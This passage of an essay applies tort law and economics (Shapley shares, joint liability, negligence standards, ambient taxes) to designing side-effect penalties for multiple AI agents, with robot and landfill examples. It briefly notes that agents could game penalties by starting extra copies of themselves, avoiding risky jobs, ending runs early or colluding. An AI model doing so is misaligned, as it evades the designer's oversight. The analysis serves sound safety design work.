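The choice of baseline can also change which firm is charged more. Suppose B runs a larger plant with a limit of 22 units, and A's limit is only 5. Measured against doing nothing, the charges are still 975 for A and 1,375 for B, because B's operation adds more to the harm. Measured against due care, A is charged 1,600 − 900 = 700 and B is charged 1,600 − 1,369 = 231, because A exceeds its limit by more.

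The split by emissions matches the Shapley share measured against doing nothing whenever harm is the square of total activity. Measured from the due-care baseline, the Shapley share divides the excess in proportion to the units above each firm's limit, 5 for A and 15 for B. For other kinds of harm, the split by emissions and the Shapley share can differ. If the fish had died only once total emissions passed 30 units, neither firm could have killed them alone, so the Shapley share would be half each, even though B emitted far more.

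### First by causation, then by responsibility

The formulas so far use only what each firm did and what followed from it. American law also compares how badly people behaved, which the American Law Institute's restatement of 2000 treats separately from causation. The jury first divides the loss by causation into parts that it can't divide further. It then assigns each person who helped to cause a part a percentage of the responsibility for it, and the percentages for each part add up to 100.

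New York's Appellate Division (2001) quoted this procedure in a case about a boy hurt when the car he was riding in hit a pickup truck with a snowplough on the front. The jury blamed the car's driver for the crash, but found that the plough's defective design had made the boy's injuries worse. It assigned 95% of the responsibility to the driver and 5% to the manufacturer, and awarded about $48 million. The appeal court ordered a new trial on how to divide responsibility, because nobody had asked the jury whether the defect worsened the head injuries, the leg injuries or both.

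The omission could easily change what the manufacturer owes. Suppose the head injuries made up 80% of the loss and the plough affected only the legs. With a flat 5% share, the manufacturer would pay for part of the head injuries, which it did nothing to cause. Under the two steps, it would pay nothing for the head and perhaps half of the 20% for the legs. One judge dissented, reasoning that the evidence gave no reasonable way to divide the boy's injuries between the defendants, which is the usual difficulty with the causal step.

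The economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey have argued that a version of the Shapley share reproduces both steps. They made the case mathematically in *How to share joint liability* (2013) and applied it to the restatement and to decided cases in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016).

Ferey and Dehez start from potential damage, the harm that some of the wrongdoers would have caused without the others. Each wrongdoer should pay at least the harm it would have caused alone, and at most the harm that its participation added. The same limits apply to every group of wrongdoers. Ferey and Dehez call a division that respects these limits "unobjectionable", and game theorists call the set of all such divisions the core.

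The upper limit is the same as the difference charge. Whether an equal split is fair to a firm can depend on the baseline. In the emissions case, if the harm is measured against doing nothing, A must pay between 225 and 975 and B between 625 and 1,375, so an equal split of 800 each is acceptable. If the harm is measured against due care, A must pay between 225 and 375 of the 1,200 excess, so an equal split of 600 each is not acceptable.

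Many divisions usually lie within the limits, and Ferey and Dehez choose among them using axioms, which are conditions that any fair rule should meet. The charges must add up to the harm. Two wrongdoers who would add the same harm to every group must pay the same. If the facts change and the harm a wrongdoer would add to each group stays the same or rises, its charge must not fall. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley share meets all three conditions. In *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023), Napel and Welter used similar reasoning for companies that had fixed prices together, and added that the division shouldn't depend on whether quantities are measured in tons or kilograms.

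The requirement that charges add up to the harm is the weakest of the axioms when applied to AI penalties. Ferey and Dehez justify it by the victim's right to full compensation and no more. No victim receives a side-effect penalty, so this justification doesn't apply, and without the requirement the remaining axioms no longer single out the Shapley share. This is an inference about penalties and doesn't affect their argument about damages.

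### What the weights do

The ordinary Shapley share treats wrongdoers as differing only in the harm they cause. Ferey and Dehez bring in fault by giving each wrongdoer a weight, with the weights adding up to one. For two agents, the charge becomes

the harm the agent would have caused alone + its weight × the joint part

With equal weights, this gives the ordinary share. Causation fixes how much harm is joint, and the weights divide it.

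The method is easiest to follow when one accident leads to another. Suppose a robot drops a crate across a warehouse aisle, which causes 6 points of delay. A second robot swerves round the crate and knocks over a rack, which adds another 6 points. A third drives into the fallen goods and spills paint, which adds 6 more. None of this would have happened if the first robot hadn't dropped the crate, and the paint wouldn't have spilled if the rack had stayed up.

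| Part of the harm | Points | Crate robot | Rack robot | Paint robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked aisle | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallen rack | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Spilled paint | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

These are the equal-weight shares. No robot is charged for damage done before it arrived, which is true of every unobjectionable division in a sequence like this. A robot's charge also doesn't depend on how much damage the robots before it caused, which Ferey and Dehez call upstream independence. If the crate had caused 60 points of delay instead of 6, the rack robot's charge would still be 5 and the paint robot's 2. If the paint robot had ignored a working sensor, the designer might give it a weight of one half and the others a quarter each. Its charge would rise from 2 to 3, and the others would fall to 10.5 and 4.5. Difference charges would be 18, 12 and 6, which add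 up to twice the total harm.

The 2001 English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* followed the same pattern. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank owed the full £53,945 because the hospital had no part in the fall. The court held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the hospital 75%, so the bank owed £81,947 in total and the hospital £84,006. Ferey and Dehez point out that these are exactly the Shapley shares with weights of 25% and 75%.

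The match is less impressive than it looks, because with two parties only one part of the loss is shared, and any percentages the court chose would have worked as weights. With three parties, the restatement lets a jury choose new percentages for each part, whereas the weighted share uses one set of weights throughout. Suppose a jury divided the fallen rack equally between the two robots responsible for it, and the spilled paint 10%, 60% and 30% among all three. The totals would be 9.6, 6.6 and 1.8 points. Ferey and Dehez are right that some set of weights gives these totals, but those weights are roughly 25%, 45% and 30%, which the jury never chose. The theory therefore gives the same totals as the two steps, but not always by the same reasoning.

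It also works less well when either cause alone would have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that each would have destroyed alone, the difference charge for each is zero. No division respects both of Ferey and Dehez's limits, because each fire-setter would have to pay at least the whole loss and at most nothing. The ordinary Shapley share still gives a sensible answer, which is half each, and Ferey and Dehez's *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* uses it to measure causal contributions in such cases.

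Shapley shares can be negative. Lando and Schweizer imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse who carelessly forgets to give it. The patient survives but suffers a setback from the lack of treatment. If death counts as a loss of 10 and the setback as 1, the doctor's share is 5 and the nurse's is −4, because the nurse's mistake prevented the death. Lando and Schweizer don't allow negative damages, so the nurse would pay nothing. A designer who used the raw formula would reward an agent for a mistake that happened to help. A difference charge would give an even larger reward, because the nurse's charge would be −9.

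Ferey and Dehez say they care more about fairness than about incentives. They acknowledge that, in some economic models of successive accidents, keeping total costs down may require the first wrongdoer to pay for all the harm and the second to pay for all the harm it added. In Mrs Webb's case, the bank would pay £165,953 and the hospital £112,008, together far more than the total loss. They think people could see this as unfair, and suggest choosing whichever unobjectionable division gives the best incentives. A designer whose only purpose is to change behaviour has no obvious reason to give up stronger incentives for fairness.

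### What does a percentage of fault measure?

In court, a judge or jury sets the weights by assessing each party's responsibility, but the law is unclear about what they should measure. Strassfeld (1992), in *Causal Comparisons*, found that courts usually compare how careless the parties were. At least sixteen American states, however, compared the strength of each party's causal contribution in some or all cases, or mixed it with carelessness. A model law, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, requires juries to consider both, and its official comment calls the two "inextricably mixed".

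Courts turned to causal strength partly because they can't always compare carelessness. A manufacturer can be strictly liable even if it was careful and only the customer who misused the product was careless. One California judge likened comparing the manufacturer's strict liability with the customer's carelessness to comparing a quart of milk with a metal bar three feet long. Strassfeld thought causal comparison was the best tool for such cases but would always be "rough and inexact". Many lawyers reject it altogether because they think that when a harm needed two causes, neither can be the greater cause.

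Deliberate harm raises a similar problem. Bublick found that most American courts that had considered the question refused to put intentional and careless wrongs on one percentage scale, some because they thought the two differed in kind. A growing minority treated the difference as one of degree.

British courts also look at both carelessness and causation. In *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), a 13-year-old girl had stepped out from behind a school minibus on a winter evening and into the path of a car. The driver had seen the bus but kept going at about 50 miles an hour. The trial judge held the girl 90% responsible, and the first appeal court reduced this to 70%. The UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50%, by three votes to two, after considering both the "causative potency" of what each person did and how blameworthy each was. Her compensation for the same accident was therefore five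 times what the trial judge would have allowed.

A designer who writes "percentage of fault" into a penalty has to decide what these courts left open. In the emissions case, carelessness could be measured by units above the limit, which would make A 25% responsible. Causal strength could be measured by units emitted, which would make A 37.5% responsible. Averaging the two gives 31.25%, but the Uniform Act does not prescribe averaging. If the designer divided the full 1,600 in proportion to these percentages, A's penalty would be 400, 600 or 500, respectively.

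The two measures also require different information. To measure carelessness, the designer needs a standard of due care for each agent, as a court does under negligence. A robot carrying urgent medicine might reasonably enter a crowded corridor when a robot carrying spare shelving should wait. To measure causal contribution, the designer needs an estimate of what would have happened if an agent had behaved differently, which a simulator can sometimes provide. Even then, the measure may not distinguish between the agents. If two robots each block half the corridor, each adds the same harm to every group it joins, and only a difference in care could justify penalizing one more than the other.

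Setting the weights by carelessness can count carelessness twice, because a Shapley share measured against due care already charges each firm for exceeding its limit. If the designer uses weights of 25% for A and 75% for B, A's charge falls from 300 to 262.50 and B's rises from 900 to 937.50. The change is small because the weights affect only the joint part of 150. It would be much larger for a harm that was almost entirely joint, such as when two robots block a corridor that neither could block alone.

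The usual side-effect penalty contains no standard of care, so it gives no basis for dividing a harm by fault. French law has a rule for dividing a loss without fault, which Bruno Deffains explains in a 2022 preface to Ferey and Dehez's paper. People who were at fault share a loss according to the gravity of their fault and their causal role. If none of them was at fault, they share it by causal role alone, or equally when nobody can establish those roles.

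## Does splitting the harm weaken each agent's reason to avoid it?

The usual side-effect penalty resembles strict liability, under which splitting the harm usually leaves each party with too little reason to avoid it. A standard of care can solve this problem, but it requires the designer to know much more.

### Two firms and one landfill

Kornhauser and Revesz imagined two firms, Row and Column, that dump hazardous waste in the same landfill. Each firm profits from the production that creates the waste and chooses how much to dump. The waste may leak later, and each extra unit adds more to the expected damage than the one before. The best amount of dumping maximizes the firms' combined benefit minus the expected damage, but each firm considers only its own benefit and what it would have to pay.

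Suppose the firms are strictly liable and share the damage in proportion to what they dumped. If Column dumps more, the damage grows and Column's bill goes up. Row's bill also goes up, because Row pays a share of the larger damage. Column has no reason to care about the increase in Row's bill, so it dumps too much. As long as both firms can pay, the result is the same whether their liability is joint and several or only several.

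Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let a firm that dumps x units gain

50x − ½x²

so that the first units are worth nearly 50 each and later ones are worth less. Let the damage be the square of the total amount dumped. The best level is then 10 units each. At that point a little more dumping is worth 50 − 10 = 40 per unit to the firm, and it adds 2 × 20 = 40 per unit to the damage.

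At 10 units each, the damage is 400 and each firm pays 200. Suppose Column considers dumping an eleventh unit, worth 39.50 to it. The damage would rise by 41, to 441, so the unit isn't worth dumping. Under an equal split, Column's bill would rise by only 20.50. Under a proportional split, Column would pay 11/21 of 441, or 231, which is 31 more than before, and Row's bill would rise by the other 10. Column gains by dumping the unit under either split.

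Each firm stops when one more unit would raise its bill by as much as the unit is worth to the firm. With an equal split, that point is where 50 − x = 2x, or about 16.7 units each. With a proportional split, it is where 50 − x = 3x, or 12.5 units each. The best level is where 50 − x = 4x, or 10 units each.

| Rule | Each firm dumps | Damage | Combined benefit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best level | 10 | 400 | 500 |
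| Proportional split | 12.5 | 625 | 469 |
| Equal split | 16.7 | 1,111 | 278 |
| No charge | 50 | 10,000 | −7,500 |

Both splits are far better than no charge, and the proportional split loses only about 6% of the possible value. When measured against doing nothing, the Shapley share equals the proportional split here, so it also leads to 12.5 units each. Ferey and Dehez argue that the Shapley share is a fair division, but that does not make it a sufficient deterrent.

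The proportional split falls short because of how the damage grows. Under this split, a little more activity by one agent adds the following amount per unit to its own bill:

(its share of all activity × marginal harm) + (the others' share × average harm per unit)

At 10 units each, this is ½ × 40 + ½ × 20 = 30, which is less than the marginal harm of 40. The average is below the marginal harm whenever each unit does more damage than the last. If every unit did the same damage, the two would be equal and a proportional split would give exactly the right incentive, though an equal split would still give too weak an incentive. If the damage levelled off as activity grew, a proportional split would discourage the agents too much.

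### What happens as more agents share the harm

With n identical agents and the same numbers, the best level for each agent is 50 ÷ (2n + 1) units. A proportional split leads to 50 ÷ (n + 2) units each, and an equal split leads to 50 ÷ 3 regardless of n.

| Number of agents | Best level for each | Proportional split | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
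| 5 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 16.7 |

The agents should all cut back as others join them, because the landfill is filling up. Under an equal split, they don't cut back at all. Each agent's penalty covers a smaller fraction of the marginal harm, but the marginal harm grows at the same rate, so the two effects cancel. Ten agents do damage of about 27,800, compared with about 570 at the best level.

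The proportional split does better, but it also gets worse as the number of agents grows. The agents end up dumping nearly twice the best amount. Ten of them produce a net value of 260 out of a possible 595, and a hundred produce 36 out of 622. The damage then offsets most of what they gain from dumping.

### When the harm doesn't grow

*Tortfest* (Dillbary, 2013) gives an example in which nobody prevents the harm. Four bystanders can each save a victim from an expected harm of $100 by spending $60, so one of them should. If the law makes all four liable and splits the damages equally, each expects to pay $25 and has no reason to spend $60 to avoid it. With fifty bystanders, none would spend more than $2.

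Lawyers call this effect dilution of liability. Earlier writers proposed avoiding it by making one person liable for everything, and some thought that even an arbitrary choice, such as the tallest bystander, would do. Dillbary points out that such a test can fail, because a trait like blue eyes may fit two bystanders or none. A designer of AI agents has an easier task because they can name the responsible agent. If any of four robots could pick up a fallen box, the designer can make one of them responsible for it and leave the others to their work.

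Dillbary also argues that dilution is sometimes desirable. Suppose campers in a forest can each spend $40 to keep their fire from spreading to a cabin worth $90. If several are careless, their fires merge and burn the cabin down. With two campers, each expects to owe $45 for carelessness, so both spend the $40. With three, each expects to owe only $30, so none spends it. Dillbary considers this the right result, since three sets of precautions would cost $120 to save a $90 cabin. If each camper values the trip at $50, camping is worthwhile even when the cabin burns.

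The campers' decisions match the best outcome because the cabin can burn down only once and all of them must take care to save it. Each camper compares $40 with a third of $90, which is the same as comparing the $120 cost of care by all three with the full $90. But a camper who expected the other two to be careful would spend the $40, because she would expect to owe the whole $90 for being careless.

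Dillbary's example of factories on a river is less favourable to dilution. Each factory earns $300, and their pollution destroys a lake worth $800 however many of them operate. One factory alone would stay closed, which is the right decision. Three factories would each expect to pay $267, so they would all operate, for a net gain of $100. But one filter costing $450 would protect the lake from all three, and sharing it would raise the net gain to $450. No factory will buy the filter alone to avoid a bill of $267, so dilution lets a worthwhile activity go ahead but loses most of its value. With two factories, each would face a bill of $400 and stay closed, even though operating with a shared filter would produce a net gain of $150.

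Dillbary's favourable examples are closest to side effects whose total harm is limited. A vase can break only once, and if ten urgent deliveries together justify breaking it, it may be right to assign each a tenth of the penalty. Delay on a crowded computing cluster has no such limit and is more like the waste in the landfill.

### Could a cleverer split solve the problem?

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied workers who share what their team produces. Only the team's total output is visible, so pay can't depend on how hard each person worked. Holmstrom proved that if the team always pays out exactly what it produces, no sharing rule leads every worker to choose the effort that is best for the team. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains that a worker gets the whole benefit of working less, while the whole team shares the loss in output.

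*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on the theorem, gives a short version of the proof. At the best level of effort, the burden on a worker of doing a little more work exactly equals the value of the output it adds. A worker will choose that level only if they receive all of the added output. Since this is true of every worker, a team of two would have to pay out two units for each extra unit it produced.

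This argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. A team could instead cut everyone's pay sharply when output falls below a target. Border shows that this doesn't help if the team must pay out everything it produces. The team can't tell from a small fall in output who slacked off, so it has to cut each worker's pay by enough to deter that worker. With n similar workers, the cuts would have to add up to about n times the lost output, but total pay can fall only by the amount of the lost output.

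The same reasoning applies when agents share a harm instead of an output, though this is an inference. If charges depend only on the total harm and always add up to it, no division can lead every agent to hold back by the best amount. This rules out equal splits and fixed percentages such as 70 and 30. It also rules out charging one agent for all of the harm when the others can add to it, because they then have no reason to hold back.

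The theorem does not apply if the charges can add up to something other than the harm. Holmstrom thought an employer could therefore be useful by running pay schemes that don't balance. Rasmusen explains that the team needs an outsider for this because, once output has fallen short, the workers would all rather share what there is than throw it away as they had agreed. A designer who subtracts points from rewards is already such an outsider, and could charge each agent for the full harm.

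More information can also help. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a balanced scheme can almost always produce the best result if the designer observes enough separate measures of output. When each agent makes a single choice, such as how fast to work, the condition is

number of measures > n ÷ (n − 1)

Ten agents would need only two measures, but two agents would need three. A single figure for total harm is never enough.

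Rasmusen found another exception, for people who dislike risk. The team can threaten to punish members at random whenever output is low, for example by giving everything to one person and fining the rest. Nobody then wants to cause a shortfall. An agent trained to maximise its average reward doesn't dislike risk, so the threat would probably have little extra effect on it.

### How a standard of care changes the answer

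Under negligence, liability depends on what each party did, and careful parties pay nothing. If everyone is careful, the charges add up to zero even though some harm remains, so Holmstrom's theorem doesn't apply.

Kornhauser and Revesz showed that negligence combined with joint and several liability leads both firms to dump the best amount. Suppose the limit is 10 units each, and firms that exceed it owe the damage above the 400 that two careful firms would cause. If Row keeps to the limit and Column dumps 15 units, Column gains an extra 187.50. But the damage rises from 400 to 625, and Column owes the whole increase of 225, so it ends up 37.50 worse off. Column would also lose by dumping any other amount above 10, because the added damage would exceed its added gain.

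Now suppose both firms dump 15 units. Together they gain an extra 375, but the damage is 900, so they owe 500 between them. No matter how the court divides the 500, at least one firm must pay more than the 187.50 it gained. That firm would do better to go back to 10 units and pay nothing. So in the only equilibrium, both firms keep to the limit. Kornhauser and Revesz found essentially the same result when careless firms owe the whole damage instead of only the excess.

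In *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, Golding (1982) proved a result similar to the landfill one for two parties whose care reduces the chance of an accident. If the law sets due care at the best level, the only equilibrium in which each party makes a definite choice is for both to take due care. This holds even if the law allows no contribution and the victim collects everything from one party.

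Several liability can fail to deter here. Suppose the court divides the excess in proportion to what each firm dumped, 10 units for Row and 15 for Column. Column's share of the 225 is 60%, or 135. The other 90 is Row's share, but Row was careful and owes nothing, so the victim bears it. Column gains 187.50 and pays only 135, so it exceeds the limit.

The failure comes from dividing the damage by activity. If the court divided it by percentages of fault, as American juries usually do, Row would have 0% of the fault and Column would owe all 225 under several liability too. A designer could make the same mistake by calculating every robot's share of a harm from its activity and then waiving the charges for robots that followed the rules. To avoid this, the designer should divide the whole excess among the robots that broke the rules.

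### The compensation principle

Lando and Schweizer proved a more general result, which they call the compensation principle. Due care here means the set of choices, one for each agent, that minimises the cost of everyone's precautions plus the harm. In the landfill, the cost of a firm's precautions is the benefit it gives up by dumping less. The principle has two conditions:

- An agent that takes due care pays nothing, whatever the others do.
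- The charges always add up to at least the excess harm, which is the harm that occurred minus the harm if everyone had taken due care.

If both hold, every equilibrium is efficient, meaning that the total of precautions and harm is as low as it can be.

The proof takes a few lines. In any equilibrium, each agent could switch to due care and would then bear only the cost of that care. Since no agent gains by switching, for each one

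cost of its actual precautions + its charge ≤ cost of its due care

Adding this up over all the agents gives

total cost of actual precautions + total charges ≤ total cost of due care

The charges are at least the excess harm, so replacing them with it can only lower the left side. Adding the harm under due care to both sides then gives

total cost of actual precautions + actual harm ≤ total cost of due care + harm under due care

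But the right side is by definition the lowest possible total, so the two sides must be equal. An equilibrium also exists, because every agent taking due care is one. If a single agent were careless, it would be liable for all the excess harm it caused, and that harm would be at least as large as what the agent saved.

The proof works for any number of agents and any way of splitting the excess, such as equally, by activity or by fault, provided that the designer charges only careless agents. Lando and Schweizer show that the Shapley share measured against due care also meets the conditions, as long as no agent receives a negative charge.

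The same split can therefore work well with a standard of care and badly without one. Under strict liability, a firm that dumps slightly less only reduces its bill slightly. Under negligence, it can avoid the bill altogether by staying within the limit of 10 units. Suppose both firms dump 12.5 units and split the whole damage of 625. Each keeps about 234 after paying. If one of them returned to the limit, it would keep 450, so even the smaller bill that results from splitting the harm is large enough to be worth avoiding.

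Some scholars had expected sharing to weaken care under negligence as well. In a 1990 article cited by Lando and Schweizer, the legal scholar Mark Grady doubted that several injurers would have enough reason to be careful. Lando and Schweizer argue that his doubt conflicts with the compensation principle, and their proof supports their argument when the standard of care is right and the charges cover the excess harm.

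Undercharging can be harmful, but it isn't always. Lando and Schweizer prove that if a rule undercharges some careless combination of choices, there are costs of care for which that combination becomes an equilibrium. Charging each agent only for the harm it added can undercharge in this way when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm on its own.

The principle is consistent with Dillbary's example, in which four bystanders share the full $100 and still do nothing. Due care has to be the best set of choices for the group, which here means one bystander acts and three do nothing. The law in the example sets the wrong standard because it requires all four to act. If it required only one named person to act, that person would owe the full $100 for doing nothing and the other three would owe nothing, so the named person would spend the $60.

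### What the designer has to know

To set the limit of 10 units, the designer must know how much each agent gains from its activity and how the harm grows. The limit also depends on the number of agents (10 units each for two agents, 4.5 each for five), so the designer must recalculate it whenever an agent joins or leaves.

The designer also has to observe what each agent did to know which ones exceeded their limits, but doesn't need to work out how much harm each agent caused. Lando and Schweizer show that if careless parties share liability for everything they caused together, the incentive to take care is still correct, because the charges cover the excess. However, a party that contributed very little may face a large bill, which may be unfair or discourage useful activity.

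The order in which the agents act also matters. Lando and Schweizer assume that the parties act at the same time. If one robot has already left a shelf in the corridor, the next robot's best choice may be a longer route that would otherwise be pointless. The designer must decide whether the second robot's standard should depend on what the first one did.

Even under a perfect standard, firms pay nothing for the harm it permits. Two careful firms do 400 of damage and owe nothing, so a third firm has too much reason to join them. With three firms, the best level is about 7.1 units each. The newcomer would then gain about 332, but the combined value, after subtracting the damage, would rise by only 36. If opening the third firm cost 100, it would open even though this would reduce the combined value. A designer that decides how many robots to deploy can take this into account. The problem is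 bigger if agents can start extra jobs or copies of themselves, since each one that kept to its limit would incur no penalty.

If a standard is too lenient, agents will do as much as it allows. If the landfill limit were 14 units, both firms would dump 14, and their combined value would be 420, compared with 469 under a proportional split with no standard. With these numbers, any limit between 7.5 and 12.5 units does better than the proportional split if both firms obey it, so the designer can set the limit up to a quarter too low or too high and still gain from having a standard.

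Whether agents obey a limit that is too strict depends on the charge for breaking it. Suppose the limit is 7.5 units and Row keeps to it. If Column owes only the damage above what two firms at the limit would cause, its best choice is to dump about 11.7 units. It gains about 168 and pays about 142, which raises the combined value from 469 to 495. If Column owed the whole damage of 367, it would obey the limit and the combined value would stay at 469.

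*Relative Fault and Efficient Negligence* describes a similar advantage of dividing losses by fault. When the standard of care is too strict, comparative fault leads people to break it only when doing so is worthwhile for society, and so does contribution among several wrongdoers. When the standard is too lenient, all the negligence rules have the same effect.

Measurement errors make the division matter again. Suppose the limit is 10 units, and a faulty sensor records one robot at 10.1 while the other is at 10. If a robot over the limit owes the whole harm, its charge jumps from 0 to 404, whereas if it owes only the excess, its charge is 4. Golding studied courts that observe care with random error. If the errors are not too large, some standard usually still leads to the best level of care, but the right standard depends on how the parties share the damages. When the parties know more than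 the court does, a rule with contribution can do better than one without it, because contribution lets the court adjust the shares as well as the standard.

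## What happens when every agent is charged for the whole harm?

A designer who can measure only the total harm, and not what each agent did, can make little use of a standard of care. Charging every agent for the whole harm can still give each one the right incentive to hold back. The problems with a full charge are mostly that it can discourage agents from taking part and let them gain by acting together.

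### Five factories

Cooter and Porat's *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (a 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) is about pollution that officials can measure in total but can't trace to its sources. In its main example, the smoke from each factory does 150 of harm. A factory can remove 30 of this by spending 15 on precautions, and another 20 by producing less, which lowers its profit by 10. Together these steps cost 25 and remove 50 of harm, so every factory should take them (economists call this abating), which leaves 100 of harm from each.

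Cooter and Porat compared three rules. Under strict total liability, each factory pays for the whole harm that all the factories cause. Under total liability for excessive harm, each pays for the whole excess, which is the total harm minus the harm that would have occurred if every factory had abated. Under proportionate liability, the factories divide the total harm equally.

With five factories, of which four already abate, the fifth faces these choices:

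| Rule | Fifth factory pays if it abates | Pays if it doesn't | Saving from abating | Worth spending 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict total liability | 500 | 550 | 50 | Yes |
| Total liability for excessive harm | 0 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Proportionate liability | 100 | 110 | 10 | No |

Under strict total liability, 400 of the fifth factory's bill comes from the other factories' smoke. The factory can't change that part, so it doesn't affect the decision. The rest is the factory's own harm, which is 100 if it abates and 150 if it doesn't, so abating saves 50. The second rule subtracts a fixed 500 from the bill, so abating still saves 50. Proportionate liability divides that saving by the number of factories, so abating costs more than it saves when there are more than two factories.

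Holmstrom's theorem about teams doesn't apply here, because the charges don't add up to the harm. When all five factories abate, the harm is 500, but the charges total 2,500 under the first rule and zero under the second.

### What the regulator has to measure

| Rule | What the regulator must measure or estimate |
|---|---|
| Strict total liability | Total harm |
| Total liability for excessive harm | Total harm, and the best level of total harm |
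| Strict liability for each factory's own harm | The harm each factory caused |
| Negligence | The harm each factory caused, the precautions it took, and the precautions it should have taken |

Proportionate liability also requires only the total harm and the number of factories, so it needs no less information than strict total liability.

The best level of total harm is the hardest figure to obtain. In Cooter and Porat's example, officials calculate it from the designs each factory must submit. For AI agents, a designer would need to know what each agent gains from its activity, as with the landfill limit. Strict total liability avoids this calculation because the designer only has to value the harm. Each agent then weighs that harm against its own gains, which the designer may know nothing about.

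Both full charges also limit how much a factory produces. Under negligence, a factory would spend 15 on precautions but, like the haulier, wouldn't reduce its activity, so its smoke would cause 120 of harm instead of 100.

Cooter and Porat suggested applying the excess rule to two hospitals, one that diagnoses melanoma and one that treats it. If 20% of the patients die and experts estimate that 15% would die under the best medical practice, each hospital would pay for the extra 5 percentage points. Nobody would have to find out whether the diagnoses were late or the treatment was poor. But the hospitals might improve their figures by turning away patients who arrive with advanced cancer. AI agents could similarly avoid jobs in places where harm is already likely.

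### A charge on total pollution

The economist Kathleen Segerson had proposed a similar charge in 1988 for farms whose fertiliser runs into the same lake. A regulator can test the water but can't easily tell which farm polluted it. As Segerson (2022), in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, explains, each farm would pay

t × total pollution

where t is the marginal harm of pollution at the best level. Economists call this an ambient tax, because it depends on the state of the surroundings.

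In the landfill example, t is 40, so each firm would pay 40 for every unit in the landfill, whoever dumped it. Each would then choose the best level of 10 units, whatever the other firm does. Under a full charge for the actual damage, Row would cut back to about 5.6 units if Column dumped 16.7, which is also the best level for the two firms together given Column's choice. Segerson's charge is easier for an agent to respond to, but the full charge leads an agent to adjust better when another misbehaves.

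The charge on total pollution is large. At 10 units each, both firms would pay 800 although the damage is only 400. The regulator can avoid this by charging only for pollution above a target:

t × (total pollution − target)

If the total falls below the target, this formula gives a negative number, so the regulator pays each firm a subsidy. Some versions omit the subsidy and charge nothing below the target.

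Another version imposes a fixed fine on everyone when the group misses its target. Segerson describes a similar approach in fisheries, where Hawaii's swordfish boats share a limit on the number of sea turtles they may catch by accident. Once boats reach such a limit, the fishery typically closes for the rest of the season.

A fixed fine can work, but it can also fail completely. Suppose each landfill firm pays 1,000 whenever the total exceeds 20 units. If both dump 10 units, neither has a reason to dump more, because it would gain at most 800 and pay 1,000. But if both dump 50 units, neither can bring the total down to 20 on its own, so both continue and pay the fine. Both outcomes are equilibria, as is an unequal split in which one firm dumps 6 units and the other 14. A charge that rises with each unit avoids this problem because every reduction lowers what a firm pays, even when the group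 is far from its target.

### Would too few agents take part?

Cooter and Porat considered participation the decisive objection to strict total liability. When five factories all abate, each pays 500 although its own smoke does only 100 of harm, so many factories worth building would never open. The regulator could correct this by paying each factory a subsidy of 400, but it must base the amount on the best level of harm, not the actual level. Otherwise the factories could increase their subsidies by polluting more.

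The excess rule and a standard of care share a milder problem. A factory that complies pays nothing for its remaining 100 of harm, so too many factories open. Cooter and Porat proposed a fixed tax of 100 on each factory. They thought this was practical because officials can count factories even when they can't measure each one's smoke.

For AI agents, the strength of the objection depends on whether an agent can avoid the charge by staying idle. This is an inference, which the landfill numbers illustrate. With three agents at their best level, each gains about 332 and the harm is about 459, so an active agent charged for the full harm ends up at about −128. If an idle agent pays nothing, it does better by staying idle. But if it still pays for the harm the other two do, it ends up at about −204, so it does better by acting.

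| Number of agents | Each agent's gain | Full charge | Result for an active agent | Result for one idle agent, if still charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 450 | 400 | 50 | −100 |
| 3 | 332 | 459 | −128 | −204 |
| 5 | 217 | 517 | −300 | −331 |
| 10 | 116 | 567 | −451 | −459 |

If idle agents are still charged, acting is better than staying idle in every row. If they aren't, at most two agents stay active, however many are available. With three available, one equilibrium has one active agent and a combined value of 417, and another has two active agents and a combined value of 500. The best possible value with three is 536.

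An agent that stands still during training usually keeps receiving rewards and penalties, so standing still wouldn't exempt it from the charge. An agent could be exempt if the designer charged only those that had touched something near the harm, or if agents could refuse a job or end their own runs early. In those cases, the designer could keep the full charge and add a fixed bonus of 204 for each agent that takes part, which corresponds to Cooter and Porat's subsidy.

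Miceli and Segerson proposed a different solution in 1991. According to Kornhauser and Revesz, it makes each actor liable for the marginal damage it causes, which leads to both the right level of care and the right decisions about entering the activity. If marginal damage means the harm that an actor's whole activity adds, the rule is a difference charge measured against doing nothing. Each of the three agents would pay 459 − 204, or about 255, and keep about 77 of its gain. The payments would total about 765, well above the harm of 459. When each unit does more damage than the last, payments under this rule always exceed the harm. Like any difference charge, the rule also requires more than a measurement of the total harm.

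### What can agents gain by acting together?

Charging each agent for the whole harm gives the right incentives only if the agents decide separately. If five factories under strict total liability agree to remove one unit of harm, each factory's charge falls by one unit, so together they save five. They would pay up to five times what the reduction is worth.

In the landfill example, two firms that colluded under a full charge would dump about 5.6 units each instead of 10. Their combined value, after subtracting the damage once, would fall from 500 to about 401. With ten firms, each would dump about 0.25 units instead of the best level of 2.4.

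Cooter and Porat's excess rule removes this incentive, because the factories save nothing by going below the target. Segerson's version with a subsidy keeps it, because it pays every firm for each unit below the target. Cooter and Porat called this problem "potentially fatal" and left the subsidy out. Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution and Cooperation*, also treated cooperation among polluters as an objection to charges on total pollution.

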